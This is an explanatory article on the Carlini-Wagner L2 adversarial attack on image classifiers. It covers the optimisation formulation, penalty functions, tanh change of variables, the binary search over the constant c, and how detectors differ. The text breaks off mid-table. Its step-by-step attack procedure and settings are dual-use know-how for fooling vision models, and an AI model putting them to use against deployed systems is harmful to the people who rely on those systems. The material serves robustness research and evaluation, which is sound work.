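# The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on image classifiers and its transfer to object detectors

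## Adversarial examples, image classifiers and object detectors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The Carlini-Wagner L2 (C&W L2) attack changes an image so slightly that a person sees little or no difference, but a neural network gives it the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced the attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, along with two related attacks that measure the size of a change in other ways, partly to break a defence called defensive distillation.

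Carlini and Wagner worked on image classifiers, models that give a whole image one label. One of their motivating cases was the self-driving car, which needs to locate pedestrians as well as recognize them. Object detectors do both by outputting boxes around objects, each with a class and a score. People often conflate two questions about detectors: whether an image made to fool a classifier also fools a detector, and what happens when an attacker applies the same method to the detector itself.

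### From pixels to a label

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels reaches a classifier as 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). The network passes these numbers through layer after layer of weights and ends with one score per class. These scores are the logits, written Z(x) for an image x. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so a last step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

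$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a picture logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". Softmax turns them into 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, and the label is "cat". Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the class with the highest logit always wins. An attacker who wants "dog" therefore has to close a gap of 2 between logits. The margin is the target class's logit minus the largest other logit, here 3 − 5 = −2, and the attack succeeds once it is positive. (Logits also hold information that the probabilities blur. A lead of 10 and a lead of 20 both come out of softmax as practically 100%.)

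Training adjusts the weights using a gradient, a list of slopes that gives, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The same calculation works for the pixels, with the weights fixed. One backward pass through the network shows, for each of the 150,528 pixel values, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the "dog" logit, and how steeply. The attacker then knows which way to change all the pixels at once. The slopes are accurate only close to the current image, so the attacker has to compute them again after a step or two.

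*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of why small changes can be enough to alter a classification. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and each value is shifted by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score. The score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight, so the effect grows with n even though no pixel value changes by more than ε. With 150,528 pixel values, an average weight size of 0.01 (an invented figure) and a shift of 1/255, or one brightness level in an 8-bit image, the score rises by about 5.9. That would be more than enough to change the cat classification. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel itself out. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that the usual ones behave linearly enough for the argument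 to apply.

### The attacker's access, aim and yardstick

A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients, so the attacker needs access to the model. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker can only observe the model's outputs. The C&W L2 attack is white-box. Carlini and Wagner argued that assuming access to the model is realistic because an attacker without it can train a substitute model, attack that, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the real target.

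An adversarial example transfers when it also fools a model it was not made for. Transfer is common but inconsistent. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples against an ordinary digit classifier and tested them on a similar network trained to resist such images, which misclassified 19.6% of them. When they made the examples against the resistant network and tested them on the ordinary one, the error rate was 40.9%. Both networks classified digits, whereas an example that transfers from a classifier to a detector must also work on a different task.

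An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Untargeted attacks are easier because the attacker can use the nearest wrong class. Carlini and Wagner considered only targeted attacks, and because some targets are much harder to reach than others, they reported results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. Two papers can report different figures for the same attack solely because they differ in whether the attack is targeted or in how the target is chosen.

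That leaves the size of the change. The L2 distance between an image x and its altered version x′ is the ordinary Euclidean distance, with every pixel value as a coordinate:

$$\|x - x'\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

A greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in total. Turning one pixel from black to white changes the image by an L2 distance of 1. Changing every pixel by 1/28, about nine brightness levels out of 255, gives the same distance, since √(784 × 1/784) = 1. The first change leaves a visible speck and the second a faint haze. Other measures separate the two. L0, which counts altered pixels, is 1 for the speck and 784 for the haze, while L∞, the largest change to any pixel, is 1 for the speck and 0.036 for the haze. L2 squares each change, so the same total change gives a smaller distance when it is spread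 over many pixels than when it is concentrated in a few. An attack that minimises L2 therefore tends to produce something like the haze.

L2 distances are not comparable across image sizes. Changing all 150,528 values of the larger colour image by a single brightness level already gives an L2 distance of about 1.5. L2 is also not a model of human vision, and Carlini and Wagner declined to argue that any of the three distances was the right one.

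### Earlier attacks

Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples for image classifiers, found them by optimisation. Ideally one would minimise the distance subject to the condition that the classifier outputs the target label, but that condition is very hard for an optimiser to handle. As Carlini and Wagner recount, Szegedy's group instead minimised c · ‖x − x′‖₂² plus the classifier's loss for the target label, while keeping all pixels between 0 and 1. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that can enforce such limits, and repeated the run with different values of c to find the closest adversarial example. This was slow, taking more than 50 seconds per image for one small-image network on a 2015 laptop. The C&W L2 attack also minimises a weighted sum of a distance and a penalty, but it uses a different penalty and applies the constant c to the penalty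 instead of the distance.

Goodfellow and colleagues went to the other extreme. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \, \mathrm{loss}(x, y))$$

With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, and a stronger network misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. These changes are large, though, since shifting all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an L2 distance of 7, seven times that of the haze described above. The method shows that a network is easy to fool but gives only a rough idea of the smallest change needed.

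*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches directly for the smallest L2 change that alters the label, without aiming for a particular new one. For a two-class linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, the smallest change that reaches the boundary is −f(x)w/‖w‖², which is parallel to the weight vector w. A deep network has curved boundaries, so DeepFool replaces each with its flat approximation at the current image, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. This greedy procedure is not guaranteed to find the true minimum. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the average change was 2.3% of the image's L2 length, against 2.4% for L-BFGS and 12% for the fast gradient sign method. The comparison is a little unfair to the fast gradient sign method, which controls the L∞ size of the change but was scored in L2. DeepFool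 nearly tied with L-BFGS but took 1.1 seconds instead of over 50, which was a real advance.

L-BFGS and DeepFool are minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that succeeds. In a fixed-budget attack, the attacker first limits the size of the change, then looks for the worst result within that limit. The standard example is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* both to attack networks and to train more robust ones. PGD takes many small gradient-sign steps, and whenever a step takes the image outside the allowed set, it moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. The fast gradient sign method is the one-step version.

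PGD gives an error rate at one perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues, for instance, reported a CIFAR-10 network that kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attack. A minimum-norm attack instead gives a distance for each image. If the smallest L2 change it finds for an image is 1.3, the attack succeeds on that image at every budget of 1.3 or more, so one set of runs gives the success rate at every budget. The distance is only an upper bound on the true minimum, so a poor search will make a model look more robust than it is.

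Minimum-norm examples also tend to sit at the decision boundary. DeepFool often stops exactly on it, so the method enlarges the final change by 2% to push the image across. An image that has only just crossed one model's boundary may well be on the correct side of another's, which is why the confidence parameter κ in the C&W attack matters for transfer. It sets the margin that the attack must reach before its penalty stops falling.

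### How a detector differs

A classifier makes one decision per image, while a detector must make an unknown number of decisions, each for a specific location in the image. *Fast R-CNN* (2015) attributes much of the extra difficulty to the many candidate locations the model must process.

Most detectors begin with a backbone, a stack of layers that turns the image into a coarser grid of features. The backbone is often a classifier without its final layers. Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, started from a network pretrained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, did the same for a very different design. Adversarial examples made for a classifier might therefore also fool a detector, but this is uncertain because further training on boxes usually alters the backbone's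 weights.

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, and *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still counts it as a leading choice where accuracy matters. The model places nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes at each position of a feature grid. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels has a grid of about 60 by 40 positions, which gives roughly 20,000 anchors. The first stage scores each anchor on whether it contains an object of any kind and corrects the box's coordinates.

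Many of these candidates cover the same object. Detectors measure the overlap of two boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one 10 pixels to the right of the other, share 9,000 pixels and cover 11,000, for an IoU of 0.82. At a shift of 20 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.67. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box, deleting every box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeating with the best box that remains. Ren and colleagues set the limit at 0.7, which would remove one of the two boxes at a 10-pixel shift but keep both at 20 pixels. About 2,000 proposals survive, and at test time at most 300 go on to the second stage. This stage computes class scores for each proposal, with "background" as an extra class, and adjusts the box again. A score threshold then removes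 weak detections, and another round of suppression removes repeats.

One-stage detectors skip the separate proposal step. YOLO, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (2015), divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes and class probabilities for all cells in a single pass. To score a box for a class, it multiplies the class probability by a confidence score for whether the box holds an object and fits it well, so a drop in either factor can remove a detection. SSD, another one-stage detector, scores a fixed set of default boxes on feature grids of several resolutions. Both YOLO and SSD still need non-maximum suppression.

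DETR, the transformer detector of Carion and colleagues, needs neither anchors nor non-maximum suppression. It outputs a fixed number of predictions, normally many more than there are objects in the image. Each prediction is either a box with a class or a "no object" label. During training, an algorithm matches every real object to exactly one prediction, which teaches the model not to produce duplicates.

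The usual accuracy score for detectors is mean average precision, or mAP. For each class, the evaluator ranks all predicted boxes by score and counts a box as correct if its IoU with a real object of that class is high enough and no higher-scoring box has already been matched to that object. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over the classes. Ren and colleagues reached 73.2% on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set, which has 20 classes. VOC conventionally uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, whereas the main score on COCO, a larger benchmark, also averages over stricter thresholds, so the same detector scores lower there.

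A successful attack lowers mAP, but the drop alone does not distinguish between missed objects, misclassified objects and false detections near real objects. mAP also depends on the ranking of the scores, not their absolute level. If an attack halved every score, mAP would not change as long as the evaluator kept the low-scoring boxes, but a system that displays only boxes scoring above 0.5 would show none.

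## How the L2 attack is formulated

### From a condition to a penalty

Given an image x and a target label t, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ that produces the label and leaves a valid image:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here C(x) is the classifier's label for x, and n is the number of pixel values. Squaring the distance does not change which δ is smallest.

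The label condition makes this problem hard. Gradient descent needs a slope, and a label has none: it stays "cat" across a whole region of images and then jumps to "dog". A change that brings the picture halfway to "dog" leaves the label exactly as it was. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the label with a function f that changes gradually with the image and is zero or negative exactly when the label is t. They then dropped the condition f ≤ 0 and added f to the distance as a penalty:

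$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The constant c sets the weight of f relative to the distance. Carlini and Wagner call the two problems equivalent in the sense that, for some positive c, the best solution to the second is also the best solution to the first. This c differs between images, so the attacker has to find it for each one.

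Dividing the whole sum by c moves the constant to the distance term, where Szegedy's group had put it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) therefore identifies f as the only difference between the two formulations. The earlier attack used cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which is −log F(x)_t, where F(x)_t is the target's probability, while Carlini and Wagner used the logits.

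### The penalty on the logits

The penalty in the L2 attack is

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The inner maximum is the largest logit among the classes other than the target. Subtracting the target's logit from it gives the gap the attacker still has to close, which is the negative of the margin. The outer maximum holds the penalty at −κ once the target's logit leads by at least κ.

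If the cat picture has logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "truck", and κ is 0, then f is 2 when the target is "dog" and 5 when it is "truck". If the search for "dog" reaches an image with logits of 4.2, 4.0 and 0.5, f drops to 0.2. If the next image has 4.0 for "cat" and 4.3 for "dog", the difference is −0.3 and f is 0. Raising the "dog" logit further no longer lowers f, so only the distance term still has a slope. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for most of their attacks.

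While the rival's logit exceeds the target's, the gradient of f is the gradient of the rival's logit minus the gradient of the target's. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that a step against this gradient can lower the rival's logit, raise the target's, or do both. If a third class overtakes the rival during the search, the inner maximum switches to that class.

Other papers write the attack in different but equivalent forms. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, which documents an IBM software library, add κ to the gap and cut the result off at 0. This shifts the penalty by a constant and leaves every slope unchanged. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, write the gap with logarithms of probabilities. This is equivalent because the logarithm of each softmax probability is the logit minus an amount that is the same for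 every class. They add that the function resembles a loss with a fixed margin of 1 that is used to train support vector machines, an older kind of classifier.

For an untargeted attack, the original label y takes the place of the target and the difference changes sign:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(Z(x')_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z(x')_i,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

For the cat picture this is again 5 − 3 = 2. Carlini and Wagner regarded an untargeted attack as a cheaper and often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong label in turn and keeping the closest result. It can be less accurate because the class with the second-highest logit is not always the nearest in distance. If the cat-dog gap of 2 shrinks by at most 4 per unit of distance, "dog" is 0.5 away. If the cat-truck gap of 5 shrinks by 20 per unit, "truck" is only 0.25 away, yet the untargeted penalty starts by steering toward "dog". (DeepFool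 avoids this particular mistake by dividing each gap by the norm of its gradient before choosing a class.)

### Keeping pixels between 0 and 1

The attack must also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Unlike L-BFGS, most optimisers for neural networks cannot enforce this constraint themselves, including Adam, which Carlini and Wagner preferred because it converged fastest. They therefore tried three other ways to enforce it.

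Projected gradient descent (PGD) moves any out-of-range value back into range after each step. This works for plain gradient descent but can cause trouble for optimisers with momentum, such as Adam, which combine the current gradient with a running average of earlier ones. Suppose a pixel has been rising for many steps and reaches 1. Projection holds it there, but the running average still points upward. If the gradient then reverses, so that a darker value would help, the next few steps may still push the pixel up.

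The second method, clipped gradient descent, lets the optimiser's variables take any value and clips the resulting pixel values only inside the penalty, which becomes f(min(max(x + δ, 0), 1)). Clipping therefore never changes the variables unexpectedly. But if a pixel value reaches 1.3, the classifier receives 1, and it still receives 1 if the value falls to 1.29. The penalty is flat there, so its gradient is zero even when a darker pixel would help.

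Carlini and Wagner built the final attack on the third method, a change of variables. For each pixel value they introduced an unrestricted number w and set

$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w) + 1\big)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1, so x′ stays between 0 and 1 whatever w is. A w of 0 gives a mid-grey 0.5, a w of 1 gives 0.88 and a w of 3 gives 0.9975. Because no value is ever out of range, there is nothing to clip, and the whole attack becomes a minimisation with no conditions attached:

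$$\min_w \; \Big\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x\Big\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\Big)$$

Some flat regions remain after the substitution. The slope of x′ with respect to w is 2x′(1 − x′), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only 0.02 for a pixel at 0.99. An exactly black or white pixel corresponds to an infinite w. Nicolae and colleagues avoid this by multiplying 2x − 1 by a constant just below 1 before inverting the tanh. With 0.999999, the value they give for the L∞ version of the attack, a black pixel starts at a w of about −7.25, where the slope is about one millionth. Such pixels are common in MNIST, where most of each image is black background. Adam compensates for much of the difference in slope by dividing each variable's step by the recent size of its gradient.

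The formulation also treats pixel values as continuous, although an image file stores whole brightness levels from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner solved the continuous problem and then rounded each value to the nearest level. Rounding matters little for an attack that shifts every pixel by 0.1, but it can undo a very small change. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a retriever that a network labels "microwave" after a change of L2 size 0.7. Spread evenly over the network's 299 by 299 colour pixels, that would be about a third of a brightness level per value, and rounding would erase it. Real changes are uneven, so part of them survives. When rounding weakened an attack, Carlini and Wagner repaired the image with a greedy search that changed one pixel value at a time. They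 report that this search never failed and that their success rates refer to the rounded images.

### What the constant c does

A linear model shows the role of c exactly. Suppose that the original class leads the target by m = 6, that the gradient g of the logit difference has norm 10 everywhere, and that κ = 0. Ignore the pixel limits. Moving the image a distance d in the steepest direction reduces the lead to 6 − 10d, so the nearest adversarial point lies at d = 0.6. Every other direction closes the gap more slowly, which leaves a problem in one variable:

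$$J(d) = d^2 + c \cdot \max(6 - 10d,\; 0)$$

Before the boundary, the slope of J is 2d − 10c. With c = 0.1, the slope reaches zero at d = 0.5, where the original class still leads by 1, so the attack fails. J is 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35 at that point and 0.36 at the boundary, because moving the remaining 0.1 adds 0.11 to the squared distance and removes only 0.10 of penalty.

To reach the boundary, J must keep falling until d = 0.6, which requires

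$$c \;\geq\; \frac{2m}{\|g\|_2^2} = \frac{12}{100} = 0.12$$

Beyond the boundary the penalty is zero and only d² is left, which rises. The minimum therefore stays at 0.6 whether c is 0.12, 1 or 1,000. (At exactly 0.6 the two classes tie, so a real attack has to end slightly further on.)

The formula also shows why no single c works for every image. If the gradient's norm is 5 instead of 10, the nearest adversarial point is twice as far away, at 1.2, but the smallest sufficient c is four times as large, at 0.48. The best c varies far more across real images. When Rony and colleagues ran the C&W attack on MNIST, it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ (about 0.0005 to 32). Networks trained on adversarial examples often needed larger values.

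A large c does no harm in the linear model. To test the effect of c on a real network, Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on MNIST with values from 0.01 to 100 and plotted the L2 distance of the resulting adversarial examples. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but the adversarial examples were further from the original images.

Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that a large c makes the first steps too greedy. The distance term has almost no effect, so the search moves in the direction in which f falls fastest. This does no harm in the linear model, because the steepest direction is the same everywhere and leads straight to the nearest boundary point. A real network has curved boundaries, and its gradient changes direction as the image changes, so the steepest direction at the original image may lead to a distant part of the boundary.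 Once the image has crossed, the distance term pulls it back toward the original, but it may settle at the nearest crossing point in that neighbourhood and miss a closer one elsewhere.

Step size also causes a problem, even in the linear model. With c = 100, the slope of J at the original image is −1,000. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 would jump to d = 10 in one step, then reduce d by 2% per step until it crossed the boundary and jumped out again. Adam's scaled steps make the jumps much smaller, but they do not remove the asymmetry between the fast move outward and the slow return. Zhang and colleagues describe the same behaviour in the C&W attack: the penalty vanishes once the image reaches the margin, the distance term brings the image back, and the search oscillates around the margin. Implementations therefore keep the closest successful image found during the search,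 rather than the last one.

Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that succeeds is often the best choice, since neither term then dominates. For 70% of the images, this rule gave a distance within 5% of the best they could get with any c, and for 98%, within 30%. The attack finds this value by a form of binary search. *Torchattacks* (2020), the description of another attack library, instead treats c as a user setting and associates larger values with stronger adversarial examples. That is misleading if "stronger" means a larger lead for the target class, because κ controls the lead. A larger c makes success more likely but usually changes the image more.

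### Seven penalties compared

Many functions other than the logit gap are zero or negative when the target class has the highest score. Carlini and Wagner compared seven, combining each with all three ways of handling the pixel limits. They attacked 1,000 random instances and searched for the best c each time. The ranking was the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they published only the MNIST figures. The table gives the mean L2 distance for randomly chosen targets, with the success rate in brackets. Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), is a smoothed version of max(z, 0).

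| Penalty | What it measures | Change of variables | Clipped descent | Projected descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| f2 | gap between probabilities, cut off at 0 | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| f3 | softplus of the gap between probabilities | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| f4 | shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
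| f5 | a logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| f6 | gap between logits, cut off at 0 | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| f7 | softplus of the gap between logits | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

The attack uses f6, with the cut-off moved from 0 to −κ. (The published formula for f5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so its exact form is uncertain.)

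The mean distances cover only successful attacks, so some of them are misleading. With the change of variables, f3 and f6 both average 3.47, but f3 failed on more than half of the instances. For the hardest targets, f2 averages 2.93 and f6 averages 6.03, but f2 succeeded on only 18% of instances. With projected descent, f3 averages 24.01 on the hardest targets. Turning an entire MNIST image from black to white is a distance of 28, so many of those successes can hardly have looked like the original digit.

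In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, cross-entropy succeeded every time, and with the change of variables its distances exceeded those of f6 by 27% for the easiest target, 25% for a random one and 29% for the hardest. The functions f2, f3 and f4, which use probabilities without a logarithm, did worse, failing on 26% to 56% of instances with random targets. Yet Carlini and Wagner named cross-entropy as the worst function and wrote that the best and worst differ by a factor of three in quality.

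The choice of pixel method mattered less for the good penalties. With f6, projected descent gave slightly smaller changes than the change of variables, both for a random target (3.41 against 3.47) and for the hardest targets (5.89 against 6.03). Clipped descent was clearly worse, at 4.11 and 7.50. All of these runs used Adam, so the conflict between projection and momentum did no visible harm here. The tanh change of variables conveniently removes the pixel limits, but these results give no reason to think the attack's strength depends on it.

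### Why a fixed c suits some penalties and not others

Carlini and Wagner attribute the poor results to how the gradient changes during the search. They made adversarial examples from the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and followed the straight line from each original to its adversarial version. The target class's logit rose almost linearly along the way, with a correlation above 0.9. Softmax turns this steady rise into an S-shaped rise in the probability, which is almost flat at first and steep near the boundary.

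A penalty built directly on the probability, such as f4, has the same shape. Carlini and Wagner's argument uses the plain distance instead of its square. In that case, a small step away from the original reduces the total only if c times the drop in the penalty exceeds the length of the step, so c has to exceed 1 divided by the gradient's size. They measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image, which requires a c of about a million. At the closest adversarial example the gradient was about ½, so a c of 2 would have been enough. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end, and the search becomes greedy in the way described above. When they let c range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average value for f4 was 10⁶, consistent with this argument. With the squared distance, the first tiny movement adds almost nothing to the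 total, but a small c would still leave the image almost unchanged.

They extend this argument to cross-entropy, where it holds for one version of the loss but not the other. An untargeted attack can try to raise the cross-entropy of the original label. With two classes and the original leading by m, this loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its slope with respect to m has size 1/(1 + eᵐ). The size is about one millionth at a lead of 14, 0.0025 at a lead of 6, and ½ at the boundary, so no single c can balance the loss against the distance throughout the search. Rony and colleagues describe the same difficulty. A trained network is often almost certain of the correct class, so the loss starts very low and grows by several orders of magnitude, which also makes it hard to choose a step size.

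A targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy of the target label, log(1 + eᵐ). Its slope is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is 0.998 at a lead of 6 and ½ at the boundary, so the push hardly changes. Zhang and colleagues draw this distinction too: cross-entropy is mostly flat when an attack tries to leave a class, but works fine when it tries to enter one. Carlini and Wagner's comparison was targeted, so a vanishing gradient is a doubtful explanation for the extra 25%. (The sign in their published formula for f1 would push the image away from the target. It would be correct if the formula referred to the original label, which is also the case where the gradient starts out tiny.)

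The results for f7 support the same conclusion. With two classes, f7 is the targeted cross-entropy minus a constant, and it came within 2% of f6. With more classes, f7 still depends only on the strongest rival class, whereas cross-entropy depends on all of them. This may explain some of the difference between f1 and f7, though the comparison did not isolate the effect.

Targeted cross-entropy has another weakness. Its penalty keeps falling after the image crosses the boundary, so a larger c pushes the image further than necessary. In the linear example, with m = 6 and a gradient norm of 10, a c of 0.24 puts the minimum at the boundary, a distance of 0.6. A c of 1 moves it to 0.77, and a c of 10 to 0.99. With the cut-off logit gap, the minimum stays at 0.6 for every c from 0.12 upward. A careful search for the smallest successful c removes most of cross-entropy's disadvantage, which fits the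 near-tie between f6 and f7, but the cut-off makes the attack less sensitive to a coarse search.

Cross-entropy also works well without the constant c. Rony and colleagues built an attack that sets the L2 size of the change directly, enlarging it after a failure and shrinking it after a success. The attack follows the gradient of the cross-entropy but rescales it to a fixed length, so the gradient's original size doesn't matter. The resulting distances were comparable to those of the C&W attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Evidently the direction of the cross-entropy gradient was good enough, and the trouble with cross-entropy came mostly from using one fixed constant to weigh its magnitude against the distance.

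## How the search is run and what it costs

The C&W L2 attack consists of two nested loops. The inner loop keeps c fixed while Adam changes the image step by step. The outer loop sets a new c based on whether the last run reached the target label. The inner loop accounts for nearly all the computation because each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network.

### The algorithm

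Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, published working code for the attack. With the settings in that file, and with two further stages that Carlini and Wagner describe but the file leaves out, the procedure for one image and one target is:

1. Convert the image to the unrestricted variables w, keeping pure black and white finite. Set c to 0.001, its lower bound to 0 and its upper bound to 10¹⁰.
2. Set the change in w to zero and clear Adam's running averages.
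3. Run the image through the network, compute the squared distance plus c times the penalty, and work backward to the gradient. Let Adam update w with a learning rate of 0.01.
4. If the target's logit leads by at least κ and the image is closer to the original than every earlier success, save it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to 10,000 times. If early abort is on, check the total loss after every tenth of the run and stop if it has not fallen by at least 0.01% since the last check.
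6. If the run produced an adversarial example, make c the new upper bound and go halfway between the bounds. If it produced none, make c the new lower bound, then multiply c by 10 if no value has succeeded yet, or go halfway between the bounds if one has.
7. Return to step 2 until nine values of c have had a run. Take the closest image saved in any of them.
8. Optionally, run gradient descent again from random points near the original.
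9. Round every pixel value to a whole brightness level, check the label, and repair the image if rounding has undone the attack.

The file stops after step 7, so anyone who saves its output as an ordinary image has to round the pixel values and check the label again.

A value of c counts as successful if any image in its run was adversarial, even if the last one was not. The search over c determines which values the attack spends its steps on. The attack then returns the adversarial image with the smallest L2 distance to the original from any run, even if that run used a larger c than the smallest that worked.

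The attack restarts from the original image for each new value of c. In their related L0 attack, which calls the L2 attack repeatedly, Carlini and Wagner saved time by starting each call from the previous solution. Restarting from the original image takes longer, but it prevents a run with too large a c from leading later runs to a distant part of the boundary.

The learning rate largely determines the size of the first step, because Adam's first step is nearly the same size for every variable, however large or small the gradient is. At a learning rate of 0.01, a mid-grey pixel moves by about 0.005, a little over one brightness level. Across a mid-grey colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives an L2 distance of 1.9. The distance term has no slope at the original image, so the first step is in effect a small fast gradient sign step, and c has no influence on it. On a large image, this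 step can go well past the boundary, and the remaining steps are then used to bring the image back. Carlini warns in the code comments that larger learning rates converge faster but to less accurate results, and that too few iterations make a large learning rate necessary.

Random restarts help because gradient descent can settle in a local minimum, where every small move makes the total worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. Carlini and Wagner draw new starting points uniformly from a ball around the original image, with a radius equal to the distance of the closest adversarial example so far. For a digit image with 784 pixels, and so 784 dimensions, only 0.04% of the ball's volume lies within 99% of its radius. Almost every new starting point is therefore about as far from the original as the closest example found, in a random direction. Ten starting points take ten times as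 much computation as one.

Rounding erases any change smaller than half a brightness level, about 0.002, and shifts larger changes by up to half a level. The erased changes can have a combined L2 distance of at most 0.055 in a 28 by 28 digit image and 0.76 in a 224 by 224 colour image.

### Searching for c

In the linear example of the previous section, the smallest sufficient c was 0.12. If every run settles at the exact minimum, Carlini's code tries these nine values:

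| Run | c | Result | Bounds afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | fails | above 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | fails | above 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.1 | fails | above 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | succeeds | 0.1 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.55 | succeeds | 0.1 to 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.325 | succeeds | 0.1 to 0.325 |
| 7 | 0.2125 | succeeds | 0.1 to 0.2125 |
| 8 | 0.156 | succeeds | 0.1 to 0.156 |
| 9 | 0.128 | succeeds | 0.1 to 0.128 |

The last value, 0.128, is 7% above the threshold. A search that starts at 0.01 reaches it one run earlier. Its ninth run then tries 0.114 and fails, so 0.128 is still the smallest value that succeeds.

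Several later implementations also begin at 0.01 but try fewer values of c. Baidu (2019) set the default to five in the port of the code it made for its Perceptron robustness benchmark. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner*, part of a security toolkit for the MindSpore deep-learning framework, also defaults to five. On the linear example, the five values are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 0.55 and 0.325, so the search ends with c at 2.7 times the threshold. This is harmless in the linear model, but on a real network it can make the change to the image larger.

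Trying only five values of c also limits the search's range. Five runs that start at 0.01 and multiply c by 10 each time end at 100, so the attack fails on any image that needs a larger c. For an image whose best c is 32, the highest that Rony and colleagues found on MNIST, the first four runs fail and the fifth succeeds at 100, leaving no runs for bisection. For the same image, nine runs starting at 0.001 reach 100 on the sixth and then try 55, 32.5 and 21.25. If every run failed, the ninth would use a c of 100,000. Carlini specifies that the initial constant is unimportant only when the number of runs is large.

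A real search can differ from the table. With c = 0.1, the minimum in the linear example lies just short of the boundary, but Adam may overshoot and cross it for a few steps. The code would then save one of those images and record 0.1 as a success. A sufficient c can also fail because the run is too short, in which case the bisection treats that c as a lower bound and never tries a smaller one. If the user asks for ten or more values of c, the last run repeats the smallest c that has worked instead of trying another midpoint.

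Early abort saves the most steps when c is far too small, because the image soon settles near the original and the loss stops falling long before the 10,000th step. Baidu turns early abort on by default and, with 1,000 steps per run, checks every 100 steps. MindSpore checks every 50. Early abort can also end a run too soon. The search oscillates near the boundary, so two checks may show no progress while it is still finding closer images.

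### Counting the steps

One step is one forward pass and one backward pass for one image. The number of steps per image and target varies by a factor of 40 between published settings:

| Setting | Values of c | Steps per value | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
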